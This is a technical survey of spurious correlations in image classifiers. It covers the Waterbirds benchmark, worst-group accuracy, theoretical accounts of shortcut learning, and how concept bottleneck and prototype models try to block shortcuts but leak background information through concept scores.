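# Interpretable bottlenecks and feature removal as training-time tools against spurious correlations

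## Shortcuts and how they are measured

An image classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds may label a photograph of a mallard in a bamboo forest "landbird". In its training photographs, nearly every waterbird had water behind it and nearly every landbird had trees, so the background predicted the label almost as well as the bird did. Machine-learning researchers call such a link a spurious correlation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite a medical example in which networks seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

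Some remedies for shortcuts try to make a model's reasoning readable. A person or another model then marks the parts that should not matter, and the developer removes them before or during training. Testing whether the removal worked requires a dataset with a known misleading cue and a score that shows how much the model relies on that cue.

### Terms

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used. The core feature is the one the task is about, such as the bird's own body when the task is to classify birds. The same feature can be core in one task and spurious in another. As the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, a model meant to recognise habitats should use the background and ignore the bird. A spuriously correlated feature is a shortcut only if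 a model relies on it to predict the label.

The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection introduces. Waterbirds live near water, so a larger and more careful collection of photographs would still contain the correlation. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of sampling that better sampling would remove.

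Standard training, which many papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, picks the network weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's prediction and $\ell$ a penalty for predicting badly. Nothing in the formula favours using the bird over the background. Every image has equal weight, so a rule that works on 95% of them removes most of the loss.

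### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, the dataset that most work in this area uses, to test a training method that needs group labels in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which includes a pixel-level outline of each bird. They labeled seabirds (such as gulls and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards) as "waterbirds", and every other species as a "landbird". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph from the Places scene collection, showing either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each class appears equally often on land and on water.

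A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and *ExMap* (2024) lists their sizes in the training set. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a hypothetical classifier that uses only the background.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
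| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

(Kirichenko and colleagues attach the same four numbers to the wrong groups, which makes landbirds on water the rarest. Sagawa and colleagues confirm that the 56 are waterbirds on land.)

The imaginary classifier gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, which is 95.0%, without any information about birds. It also gets all 240 mismatched images wrong. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers report the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest:

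$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \Pr\big[\, f_\theta(x) = y \;\big|\; (x,y) \in g \,\big]$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write the same quantity as an error, the maximum over groups of the share of wrong answers. For the background-only classifier worst-group accuracy is 0%.

Published average accuracies on Waterbirds depend on how the test groups are weighted. Half of each class in the test set appears on the wrong background, so the background-only classifier would score 50% if every image counted equally. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group by its share of the training set, which brings the score back to 95%. With that weighting, a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose little more than one percentage point.

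Real networks fall between a classifier that uses only the background and a good one. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, that had already been trained on a large general image collection. After one pass through the Waterbirds training images, it had 93.8% average and 6.7% worst-group accuracy on the test set, close to the 95% and 0% of the background-only classifier. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was still only 60.0%. The network had fitted the rare training images without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

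Low worst-group accuracy does not always mean that a model has learned a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on birds against plain grey, so the background could not predict the label, and then tested it on ordinary Waterbirds images. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.2%, hardly better than the 73.8% of a network trained on the usual biased images. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently lower accuracy too. A network trained on Waterbirds images with balanced backgrounds reached 91.9%, which is a fairer estimate of what a remedy could achieve.

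### Why networks learn shortcuts

The usual explanation is that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that reduces the loss, picks up easy and common patterns before difficult ones. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, make this precise with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. Each eigenvector $v_i$ of the matrix is a pattern across the training examples. In the simplest setting (a very wide network and squared error) the remaining error along that pattern shrinks with training time $t$ as

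$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalue. If the shortcut's eigenvalue is ten times that of the core feature, the error along the shortcut has dropped to 1% while the error along the core feature still stands at 63%. Lim and colleagues prove for linear networks that patterns shared by large clusters of examples have the larger eigenvalues, and matched images form by far the largest clusters in a biased dataset. On Waterbirds, the patterns with large eigenvalues in a small nonlinear network did indeed centre on the background. They also show that the shortcut keeps more influence on the output after training has converged, as long as the examples within a cluster vary.

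How common a cue is can be traded against how easy it is. In a related model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which the spurious feature grows faster early in training:

$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^{c}$$

with $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ the strengths of the spurious and core features. If $\alpha$ is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, then at the 95% of Waterbirds the background needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird.

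*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows why the core feature may never catch up with a shortcut that is learned first. In the paper's artificial task, the label depends on whether two input coordinates differ (the core feature), so neither coordinate helps alone. A third coordinate, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. The network then classifies the great majority of examples with confidence, and because those examples contribute almost nothing to further updates, the core feature stops growing. As the number of input dimensions rises, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0 on those where it does not.

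That proof covers an extreme case in which the minority's share shrinks towards zero. When the share is fixed, simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the network can still learn the core feature while retaining the spurious one, and that separate sets of neurons come to represent the two features. This is encouraging for removing shortcuts from inside a network, though some runs used networks with only ten hidden neurons.

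Theorists disagree about how general the preference for shortcuts is. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, whereas descent on small random batches favours core features because the batches add noise. This result may be compatible with LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, which assumes batches large enough to average out most of the noise. But Sagawa and colleagues trained on batches of 128 images and still saw only 60.0% accuracy in the worst group, so the noise of small batches is not enough to prevent shortcut learning on Waterbirds.

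The effect of removing a shortcut depends heavily on whether the network failed to learn the core feature or learned it but gave the shortcut more weight. If a network never learned to recognise the bird, removing the background leaves it with nothing useful. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing standard networks the Waterbirds test birds on plain grey. The network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images rose to 93.7%. Another, trained with no mismatched images at all, rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both had learned usable features of the birds, but the background had more influence on their predictions. They had started from pre-trained weights, which surely helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in smaller networks trained from scratch on artificial images. The exception was when the spurious correlation was perfect and the core feature was far harder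 to learn than the shortcut.

### CelebA, MetaShift and ISIC

Three other image datasets are often used alongside Waterbirds. One is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Sagawa and colleagues use hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and a standard network averaged 94.8% accuracy but reached only 41.1% on its worst group.

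Liang and Zou (2022) assembled MetaShift from everyday photographs labeled with the objects and settings in them. One of its tasks is to tell cats from dogs when most cats in the training images are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. As the share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs among the 1,700 training images fell from 12% to 1%, the worst-group accuracy of standard training fell from 71.5% to 56.2%.

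The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive holds images of skin lesions that a model must classify as benign or malignant. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) found coloured patches in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. A standard network trained on these images learned to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion was benign.

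Scores on MetaShift and ISIC are hard to compare between papers because each name covers several datasets. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses an indoor/outdoor MetaShift with 2,738 training images from a different photograph collection. *HSFM* (2026) trains on images of cats on sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, then tests on images of both animals with shelves. Because the training backgrounds are absent at test time, this is a milder test of reliance on them than pairing each animal with the other's background. MetaShift's labels are also unreliable. *SwordBench* (2026) excluded the dataset after a manual check of cat and dog images found many that showed the wrong animal or lacked the object named in the label.

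In ISIC, the group that matters most, malignant lesions with a patch, has no images. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) counts patches in 8,349 of 17,881 benign images and in none of 2,513 malignant ones, and creates the missing group by pasting patches onto 479 malignant test images. *S$^2$COPE* (2026) similarly adds patches to malignant images that a standard classifier had got right, and the classifier then gets 74.9% of them wrong. Enouen and Galhotra track seven artefacts in ISIC, including patches, rulers, hair and ink. Each can be present or absent, which gives 128 combinations, too many for a useful worst-group score, so they report AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one.

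### Two outcomes of removing a shortcut

If removing background features from a bird classifier raises its worst-group accuracy, the model may now be using the core feature, the bird, or it may be using another shortcut, perhaps a cue that nobody marked or another trace of the same background.

Enouen and Galhotra found that a concept bottleneck model, which scores named concepts and then predicts the label from those scores alone, replaced deleted spurious concepts with new ones. Users deleted the concepts they judged spurious, and the model was then retrained in the ordinary way. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 25.8% to 33.2%, but the retrained model still used the background, through new concepts such as "bamboo" for landbirds. To tell whether an edit has stopped a model from using spurious cues or only led it to use different ones, one has to examine what the model uses afterwards,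 or test it on images where the replacement cue also points to the wrong label.

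## How a concept bottleneck is meant to block a shortcut

The model that Enouen and Galhotra edited derives from a design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). The design suits tasks where experts reason in named concepts. A radiologist grades arthritis in a knee X-ray by looking for bone spurs and narrow joint spaces, and a birdwatcher identifies a species by its wing colour and beak shape. In a concept bottleneck model, the image can affect the predicted label only through such concepts. The hope is that if every concept describes the bird, the background can no longer determine the label.

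### From image to concepts to label

The model has two parts. A concept predictor $g$ turns an image $x$ into $k$ concept scores, and a label predictor $f$ turns the scores into a label:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c) = f(g(x))$$

Koh and colleagues build a concept bottleneck by resizing one layer of an ordinary image network to $k$ units and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict one concept. Every training image then needs $k$ concept labels as well as its class label, but at test time the model needs only the image.

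Their bird task uses 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, from the Caltech-UCSD collection that also supplied the birds for Waterbirds. The label predictor is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the 112 concept scores, with weights anyone can read. The attribute labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, they label every crow as having black wings. The concept labels therefore depend only on the species, which matters for the robustness argument below.

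There are two kinds of error to reduce. $L_C$ measures how far a predicted concept is from the true one, and $L_Y$ does the same for the class label. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of combining them:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the images and, separately, fits $f$ to the true concepts. The two parts meet only at test time, when $f$ receives predicted concepts.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the predictions of $g$, so $f$ can adjust to the mistakes that $g$ makes.
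- Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors relative to label errors. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes a standard network, and as $\lambda$ grows, the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.01$ for the bird data. With a value this small, a unit can drift away from its concept when that helps predict the label, which is one source of leakage.

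On the bird images, the joint bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the test set, compared with 17.5% for the standard model. On 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten clinical findings as concepts, all three bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard model.

### Correcting a concept at test time

Since the label depends only on the concept scores, a person can overwrite a score and recompute the label with $f$. A radiologist who sees that an imaging artefact was scored as a bone spur can set the bone-spur score to "absent" and see whether the predicted grade changes. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the true values. On the X-rays, which are graded from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade.

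For the birds, the sequential and joint label predictors take raw scores rather than yes-or-no values, so there is no true score to copy in. Koh and colleagues instead set the score to the 5th percentile of its training values for "absent" and to the 95th for "present". They also corrected related attributes together, since a person who names the wing colour determines every wing-colour attribute.

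Corrections worked best with independent training, because $f$ had learned from true concepts. Corrections failed when joint training put too little weight on the concepts. In an X-ray model with $\lambda = 0.01$, the middle layer matched the concepts so poorly that inserting the true values slightly increased the error.

Correcting a concept score repairs only one prediction, and Enouen and Galhotra point out that the same flaw returns with the next image. If a network has learned to infer "webbed feet" from water, someone would have to notice and correct the score for every waterbird on land. A lasting repair has to change the model itself, for instance by deleting concepts. Without one, any protection against shortcuts has to come from how the network learns its concepts.

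### Why sharing concepts should weaken a shortcut

Koh and colleagues argue that a concept is less closely tied to any one background than a label is, because several classes share each concept. Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of each of ten species, and each species always appears against its own background. If species A's background is a forest, the rule "forest means species A, and anything else means another species" is right on all 1,000 photographs.

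Now suppose that five of the ten species, including A, have a hooked beak. The beak is present in 500 photographs, but the rule "forest means hooked beak" finds only 100 of them. The rule is right on 600 of the 1,000 photographs, while always giving the same answer would be right on 500. With more classes, the link between the concept and a single background becomes weaker still. If 40 of 200 species share a concept, a background that correlates perfectly with one of those species has a correlation of only 0.14 with the concept.

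Sharing a concept across species makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not remove it. The background still determines the species, and the species determines the concept labels. A network could memorise that forests and four other settings go with hooked beaks, and this longer rule would again be right on all 1,000 photographs. But it would have to learn five separate patterns of 100 images each, while the beak is one pattern across 500. Lim and colleagues found that networks learn the patterns of large clusters first, which suggests that the network would learn the beak before the backgrounds, provided the beak is not much harder to see.

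The argument also needs many classes with many different backgrounds, and Waterbirds has only two of each. If backgrounds are random within each class, a little algebra gives

$$\rho(\text{concept, background}) = \rho(\text{concept, label}) \times \rho(\text{label, background})$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation coefficient. The group sizes in the Waterbirds training set put the last term at 0.87. A concept with a correlation of 0.7 with "waterbird" therefore has a correlation of 0.61 with water. In a two-class task like this one, the concepts that say most about the label are also the ones most tied to the background, so sharing offers little protection.

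### The TravelingBirds experiment

To test the argument, Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds. They pasted cut-out birds onto new backgrounds, as in Waterbirds, but gave each of the 200 species its own randomly chosen category of place. They shuffled the assignment for the test images, so a cuckoo always shown on a forest path in training might appear in a coffee shop. This is a harsher test than Waterbirds because the training set has no mismatched images and every species has a different category of background in the test set.

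The table sets the results beside those for the same kinds of model trained and tested on the original photographs.

| Model | Species error, original | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, original | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
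| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

All three bottlenecks beat the standard model by 13 to 15 percentage points on the shifted backgrounds but did worse than it on the original photographs. How they were trained made almost no difference, which is some evidence for the sharing argument, since sharing is common to all three.

The bottlenecks still got about half of the birds wrong, which the concept errors may explain. An error of 3.1% across 112 concepts means about 3.5 wrong concepts per image, and 6.9% means nearly eight. The background probably still influenced the concept predictor, as the longer rule about five settings would allow. Pasted birds may also be harder to recognise than birds in their own surroundings, and the table does not separate the two effects.

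Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and say that whether a bottleneck is more robust depends on the set of concepts and the kind of shift. They would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help. Their 112 attributes were favourable because they all describe birds, not places. They also warn that high concept accuracy on held-out images proves little if those images have the same skew as the training set. A model that infers beak attributes from forest backgrounds would still score well on such images.

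### Text concepts scored by a vision-language model

Few datasets come with 112 attributes per image, so later designs are meant to obtain concepts without concept labels on the training images. As a result, they lose the careful choice of concepts that the TravelingBirds experiment depended on.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a network that has already been trained and leave it unchanged. For each concept they take 50 pairs of images with and without it, which may come from another dataset, and compute the network's internal features for them. They then find the flat boundary that best separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, $v_j$, represents the concept, and the score of a new image with features $h(x)$ is the length of its projection, up to scale:

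$$\hat c_j = \frac{\langle h(x),\, v_j \rangle}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}$$

If there are no example images, CLIP can supply the direction. CLIP is a vision-language model that maps pictures and captions into one vector space, so that a picture lies close to text that describes it. The vector for the word "stripes" can then serve as $v_j$ for stripes. A sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero, predicts the label from the scores.

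The concept names come from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday relations such as "a cat has whiskers". For each class, Yuksekgonul and colleagues look up its parts, materials and properties, the categories it belongs to and the larger things it is part of. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the bottleneck with CLIP concepts reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the original model. A hybrid version, which adds a second path from the features directly to the label, reached 69.1%. Because this path bypasses the concepts, any shortcut in the features can still affect the prediction.

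The label-free model of Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, works with any backbone. The list of concepts comes from GPT-3, a large language model. One prompt asks for the most important features for recognising a class, another for its broader categories, and a third for "the things most commonly seen around" it. CLIP then scores every training image against every concept, and a linear layer on top of the backbone learns to reproduce the scores. If $q_j$ lists the outputs of unit $j$ over the training images and $p_j$ lists CLIP's scores for concept $j$, both standardised, training maximises

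$$\text{sim}(q_j, p_j) = \frac{q_j^3 \cdot p_j^3}{\lVert q_j^3 \rVert \, \lVert p_j^3 \rVert}$$

with the cubes taken entry by entry, so that the images with the strongest scores count most. The final layer keeps 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, this model reached 72.0% accuracy against 76.1% for the original network.

### How "beach" becomes a concept

The third GPT-3 prompt is explicitly for context, and no later step is designed to remove it. Oikarinen and colleagues drop concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name, too similar to another concept, apparently absent from the training images, or poorly reproduced by the new layer. No filter checks whether the concept is part of the object. For CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include ships and cars, the filters reduced 177 concepts to 142. They removed "the ocean" and "a street"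 as duplicates of "the sea" and "a road", which they kept. The sea can help to identify ships, but that cue fails for a ship in dry dock.

The designer has some control over whether scenery enters the concept list. For the bird dataset, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the prompt that asks for important features, which makes scenery less likely to appear.

A bottleneck built from ConceptNet can still let a shortcut through. The relations it uses concern parts and properties, but the vocabulary pools the concepts of all classes, and each class can put weight on any of them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a post-hoc bottleneck on household and street photographs with known context biases. The five concepts with the largest weights included "dining table" for the class "cup", "intersection" for "car", and "toilet" for "hair drier".

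On Waterbirds, Enouen and Galhotra found the same with a post-hoc bottleneck that used CLIP. The top five concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "harbor" and "lake", and those for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". They argue that a bottleneck with hand-labeled concepts can also learn shortcuts. Its vocabulary doesn't include the background, so the shortcut is encoded in concepts whose names don't reveal it, whereas an open vocabulary makes it visible.

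Making a shortcut visible does not reduce the model's reliance on it. Before any editing, this kind of bottleneck had far lower worst-group accuracy than Sagawa and colleagues' standard networks, both on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where its accuracy was only 8.7%. The backbones differ, so the gap does not fairly measure the harm done by a bottleneck, but these models plainly relied on the spurious feature. An open vocabulary gives up the protection that Koh and colleagues hoped for in exchange for a list of concepts that a person can inspect and edit.

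The list is useful only if the names are accurate. Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowdworkers the ten images that most activated each of 4,505 concept units and asked whether the unit's name fitted. The crowdworkers agreed or strongly agreed in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for automatically named units of an ordinary network. Nearly a quarter of the ratings for the concept units were neutral or negative.

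Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is also unreliable on specialised image terms such as "blue whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. For chest X-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) has GPT-4o propose the concepts and a version of CLIP trained on medical images score them. It drops any concept that matches no training image well and clusters the remaining scores into "present" and "absent". *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that CLIP's concept labels are noisy and often incomplete even on everyday photographs. Its experiments keep as few as 3% of the labels to test whether modelling how concepts occur together can make up for the missing ones.

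### Prototypes: image patches as concepts

A different family of models does without words. ProtoPNet, the network that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced, compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. A convolutional network turns the image into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors, each of which describes one region. A prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length, and its score is high if any region $z$ lies close to it:

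$$s_j(x) = \max_{z} \; \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.95 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.45 on the head of a Brewer's sparrow. A linear layer adds up the scores of all prototypes to predict the species.

Each class has its own ten prototypes, and training has three stages. First, gradient descent adjusts the network and the prototypes together. Besides the usual loss, one term pulls some region of every image towards a prototype of its own class, and another pushes all regions away from the prototypes of other classes. Next, the procedure replaces each prototype with the nearest region of a training image from its class, so that a person can look at it. The last stage tunes the weights of the linear layer.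 According to the review *This looks like what?* (2025), researchers regard such a model as interpretable because its decision layer is simple and uses only the prototypes, which show real parts of the data.

Nothing in this procedure favours the bird over the background. The training loss discourages the sharing across classes that helped in TravelingBirds, because it rewards prototypes that occur in only one class. A patch of forest that appears behind a single species fits that criterion as well as the bird's head does. Chen and colleagues cropped their photographs to the bird before training, which removed much of the background, but background patches still appeared among the prototypes. According to *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024), when a test image resembles prototypes from several classes, those prototypes tend to show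 background patterns.

Enouen and Galhotra trained a later prototype model, PIP-Net, on uncropped Waterbirds images. Two of its six most active prototypes showed bamboo. Its average accuracy was 92.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was 71.9%, far above the post-hoc bottleneck's. PIP-Net also learns many more concepts, roughly 100 to 200 compared with 10 to 30, so a person has more to check, and each concept is a set of patches instead of a word. If a patch contains both a claw and the branch beneath it, a person can't tell from the patch which of the two the model responds to.

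### Taking the concepts from the network itself

Concept lists written in advance can miss what a network uses, or name things that no image shows. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that language models proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report" as concepts for skin lesions. Their method instead starts from features that a trained network already has. It extracts them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

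GPT-4.1 names each feature after comparing ten images that activate it with ten that do not. De Santis and colleagues treat the name as a hypothesis, so they have GPT-4.1 mark the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. They then train a new concept layer on those marks instead of using the autoencoder's features directly. To keep explanations short, they limit the average number of concepts that account for 95% of a class score. With a limit of five, the model reached 73.7% on the bird collection, compared with 76.7% for the original network and 58.1% for the label-free model under the same limit.

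This method should find and name any shortcut the original network has learned, because it draws on whatever the network represents. But the names can be misleading. For example, some of the minor concepts for ordinary moles in the skin-lesion model were terms for skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that the highlighting in the images shown to GPT-4.1 caused this and that the model does not rely on skin tone, but the list of concepts alone is not enough to tell whether they are right.

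*AnyBottle*, by Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), aims for a list short enough to check. It also begins with a sparse autoencoder, but it adds concepts one at a time to imitate a "teacher", an ordinary classifier trained on the same backbone. At each step it fits the teacher's outputs $Y$ as well as it can with the concepts chosen so far and computes the remainder $R$. It then looks at the images with the largest remainder, finds regions that matter to the teacher but not yet to the bottleneck, and takes candidate concepts from those regions. The winner is the candidate whose activations $a_j$ across the dataset best match the remainder:

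$$j^\ast = \arg\max_j \frac{\lVert a_j^{\top} R \rVert}{\lVert a_j \rVert}$$

On five of six image datasets, this approach used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the whole dictionary. For three of the simpler datasets, 27 or fewer concepts were enough to reach 90% of the bottleneck's full accuracy. The skin lesion dataset needed 135 to reach that level, so the list of concepts is long in one of the fields where shortcuts are best documented.

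Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that the method selects concepts for agreement with the teacher, not for correctness. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck does too. They expect the shortcut to be easier to spot in a list of a few dozen concept names, but they did not test whether people spot it.

A concept may have a sensible name while the model relies on it for the wrong reason. De Santis and colleagues describe a related limit of all concept bottlenecks, which is that the final layer is readable but the part that computes the concept scores is still a black box. A unit called "webbed feet" may respond partly to water, and someone reading the list of concepts would have no reason to remove it.

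## How shortcut information leaks through a bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck, the model predicts the label from the concept scores alone, but a score is usually a real number and can hold more than a yes-or-no answer. If the "hooked beak" score is 0.9 for hooked beaks over water and 0.8 for hooked beaks over land, it correctly indicates a hooked beak in both cases but also reveals the background. Researchers use the term "leakage" for information in a concept's score that goes beyond the concept and helps predict the label.

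### Why a score can hold more than its concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training loss. The loss rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole image and still achieve a low loss.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, using points in a plane that form four clusters at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is present in the two upper clusters, and the label alternates from bottom to top as 0, 1, 0, 1, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. A concept predictor that scores points by their height gets the concept right, but its scores also distinguish the four clusters. When Lockhart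 and colleagues gave each point the majority label of the three points with the closest scores, label accuracy was 85.6%. With scores rounded to 0 or 1, it was 49.5%, no better than chance.

A linear label predictor can't pick out alternating bands from a single score, but it can combine two scores. Suppose that "hooked beak" and "curved bill" are present in exactly the same birds. Let $c$ be 1 for those birds and 0 for others, let $b$ be 1 over water and 0 over land, and let the two scores be

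$$\hat c_1 = c + 0.2\,b, \qquad \hat c_2 = c$$

Either score, thresholded at 0.5, classifies the beak correctly in every image. But $5\hat c_1 - 5\hat c_2 = b$, so a label predictor with weights of 5 and −5 classifies birds by background alone, even though someone inspecting the bottleneck would see only two legitimate beak concepts.

### Measuring leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information that the scores $\hat c$ give about the label $y$ once the true concepts $c$ are known:

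$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the label given the true concepts, and the second is the uncertainty given both the true concepts and the scores. The difference is zero if the scores add no information about the label beyond what the true concepts provide.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms. In task leakage, a score says more about the label than its concept does. In inter-concept leakage, it says more about another concept than its own concept does:

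$$\text{task: } I(\hat c_i; y) > I(c_i; y) \qquad\qquad \text{inter-concept: } I(\hat c_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j)$$

A careful list of bird concepts doesn't mention the background, so a background shortcut in a beak score would normally count as task leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrate task leakage with handwritten digits. The task is to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only two concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts are false for every remaining image. They trained the concept predictor first, without the odd/even labels, and then trained a label predictor on its two probabilities. Half of the digits are odd, so the true concept values support only 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%.

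The concept predictor was trained only on negative examples, but its probabilities still varied from image to image. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the digit images differ most, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. Because the concepts never vary, $H(y \mid c)$ is one bit. A predictor that is right 69% of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits of uncertainty, so the scores leaked at least 0.11 bits.

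Leakage grows when the concept list omits something the task needs. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, three independent yes-or-no concepts determine the label, which is positive if at least two of them are present. A model given only two of the concepts can be at most 75% accurate, because those two determine the label only when they agree. But a jointly trained bottleneck with just those two concepts was more than 90% accurate. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, where a score without leakage would give 0.5. Adding an extra unit for the missing concept did not help, because the unit did not reliably learn it.

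Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees to find which examples leakage affects. They first fit a tree to the true yes-or-no concepts, so that each leaf holds examples that those concepts can't usefully separate further. Within each leaf, they replace the concepts on the path to it with their real-valued scores and try to split again, with the same minimum leaf size. If a split now succeeds, the extra information must have come from the scores, and the drop in entropy estimates how much leaked. On a bird dataset, this could identify a group of birds with identical concepts that the model still separates. Someone would have to look at the images to learn whether the model separates them by a finer detail of the bird or by the background.

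### Bottlenecks built on meaningless concepts

If a bottleneck gets its accuracy from the meaning of its concepts, it should fail when the concepts mean nothing. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this by dividing the space of digit images with random flat boundaries and using the side of each boundary an image fell on as a concept. The task was again to predict whether the digit was odd or even, and a network that used the pixels directly was 99% accurate.

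| Random concepts | Accuracy with true yes-or-no values | Accuracy with real-valued scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Real-valued scores always gave higher accuracy than yes-or-no values, and the gap widened with the number of concepts. But even the yes-or-no values of 100 meaningless concepts were enough to reach 78.3% accuracy, because together they locate an image fairly precisely.

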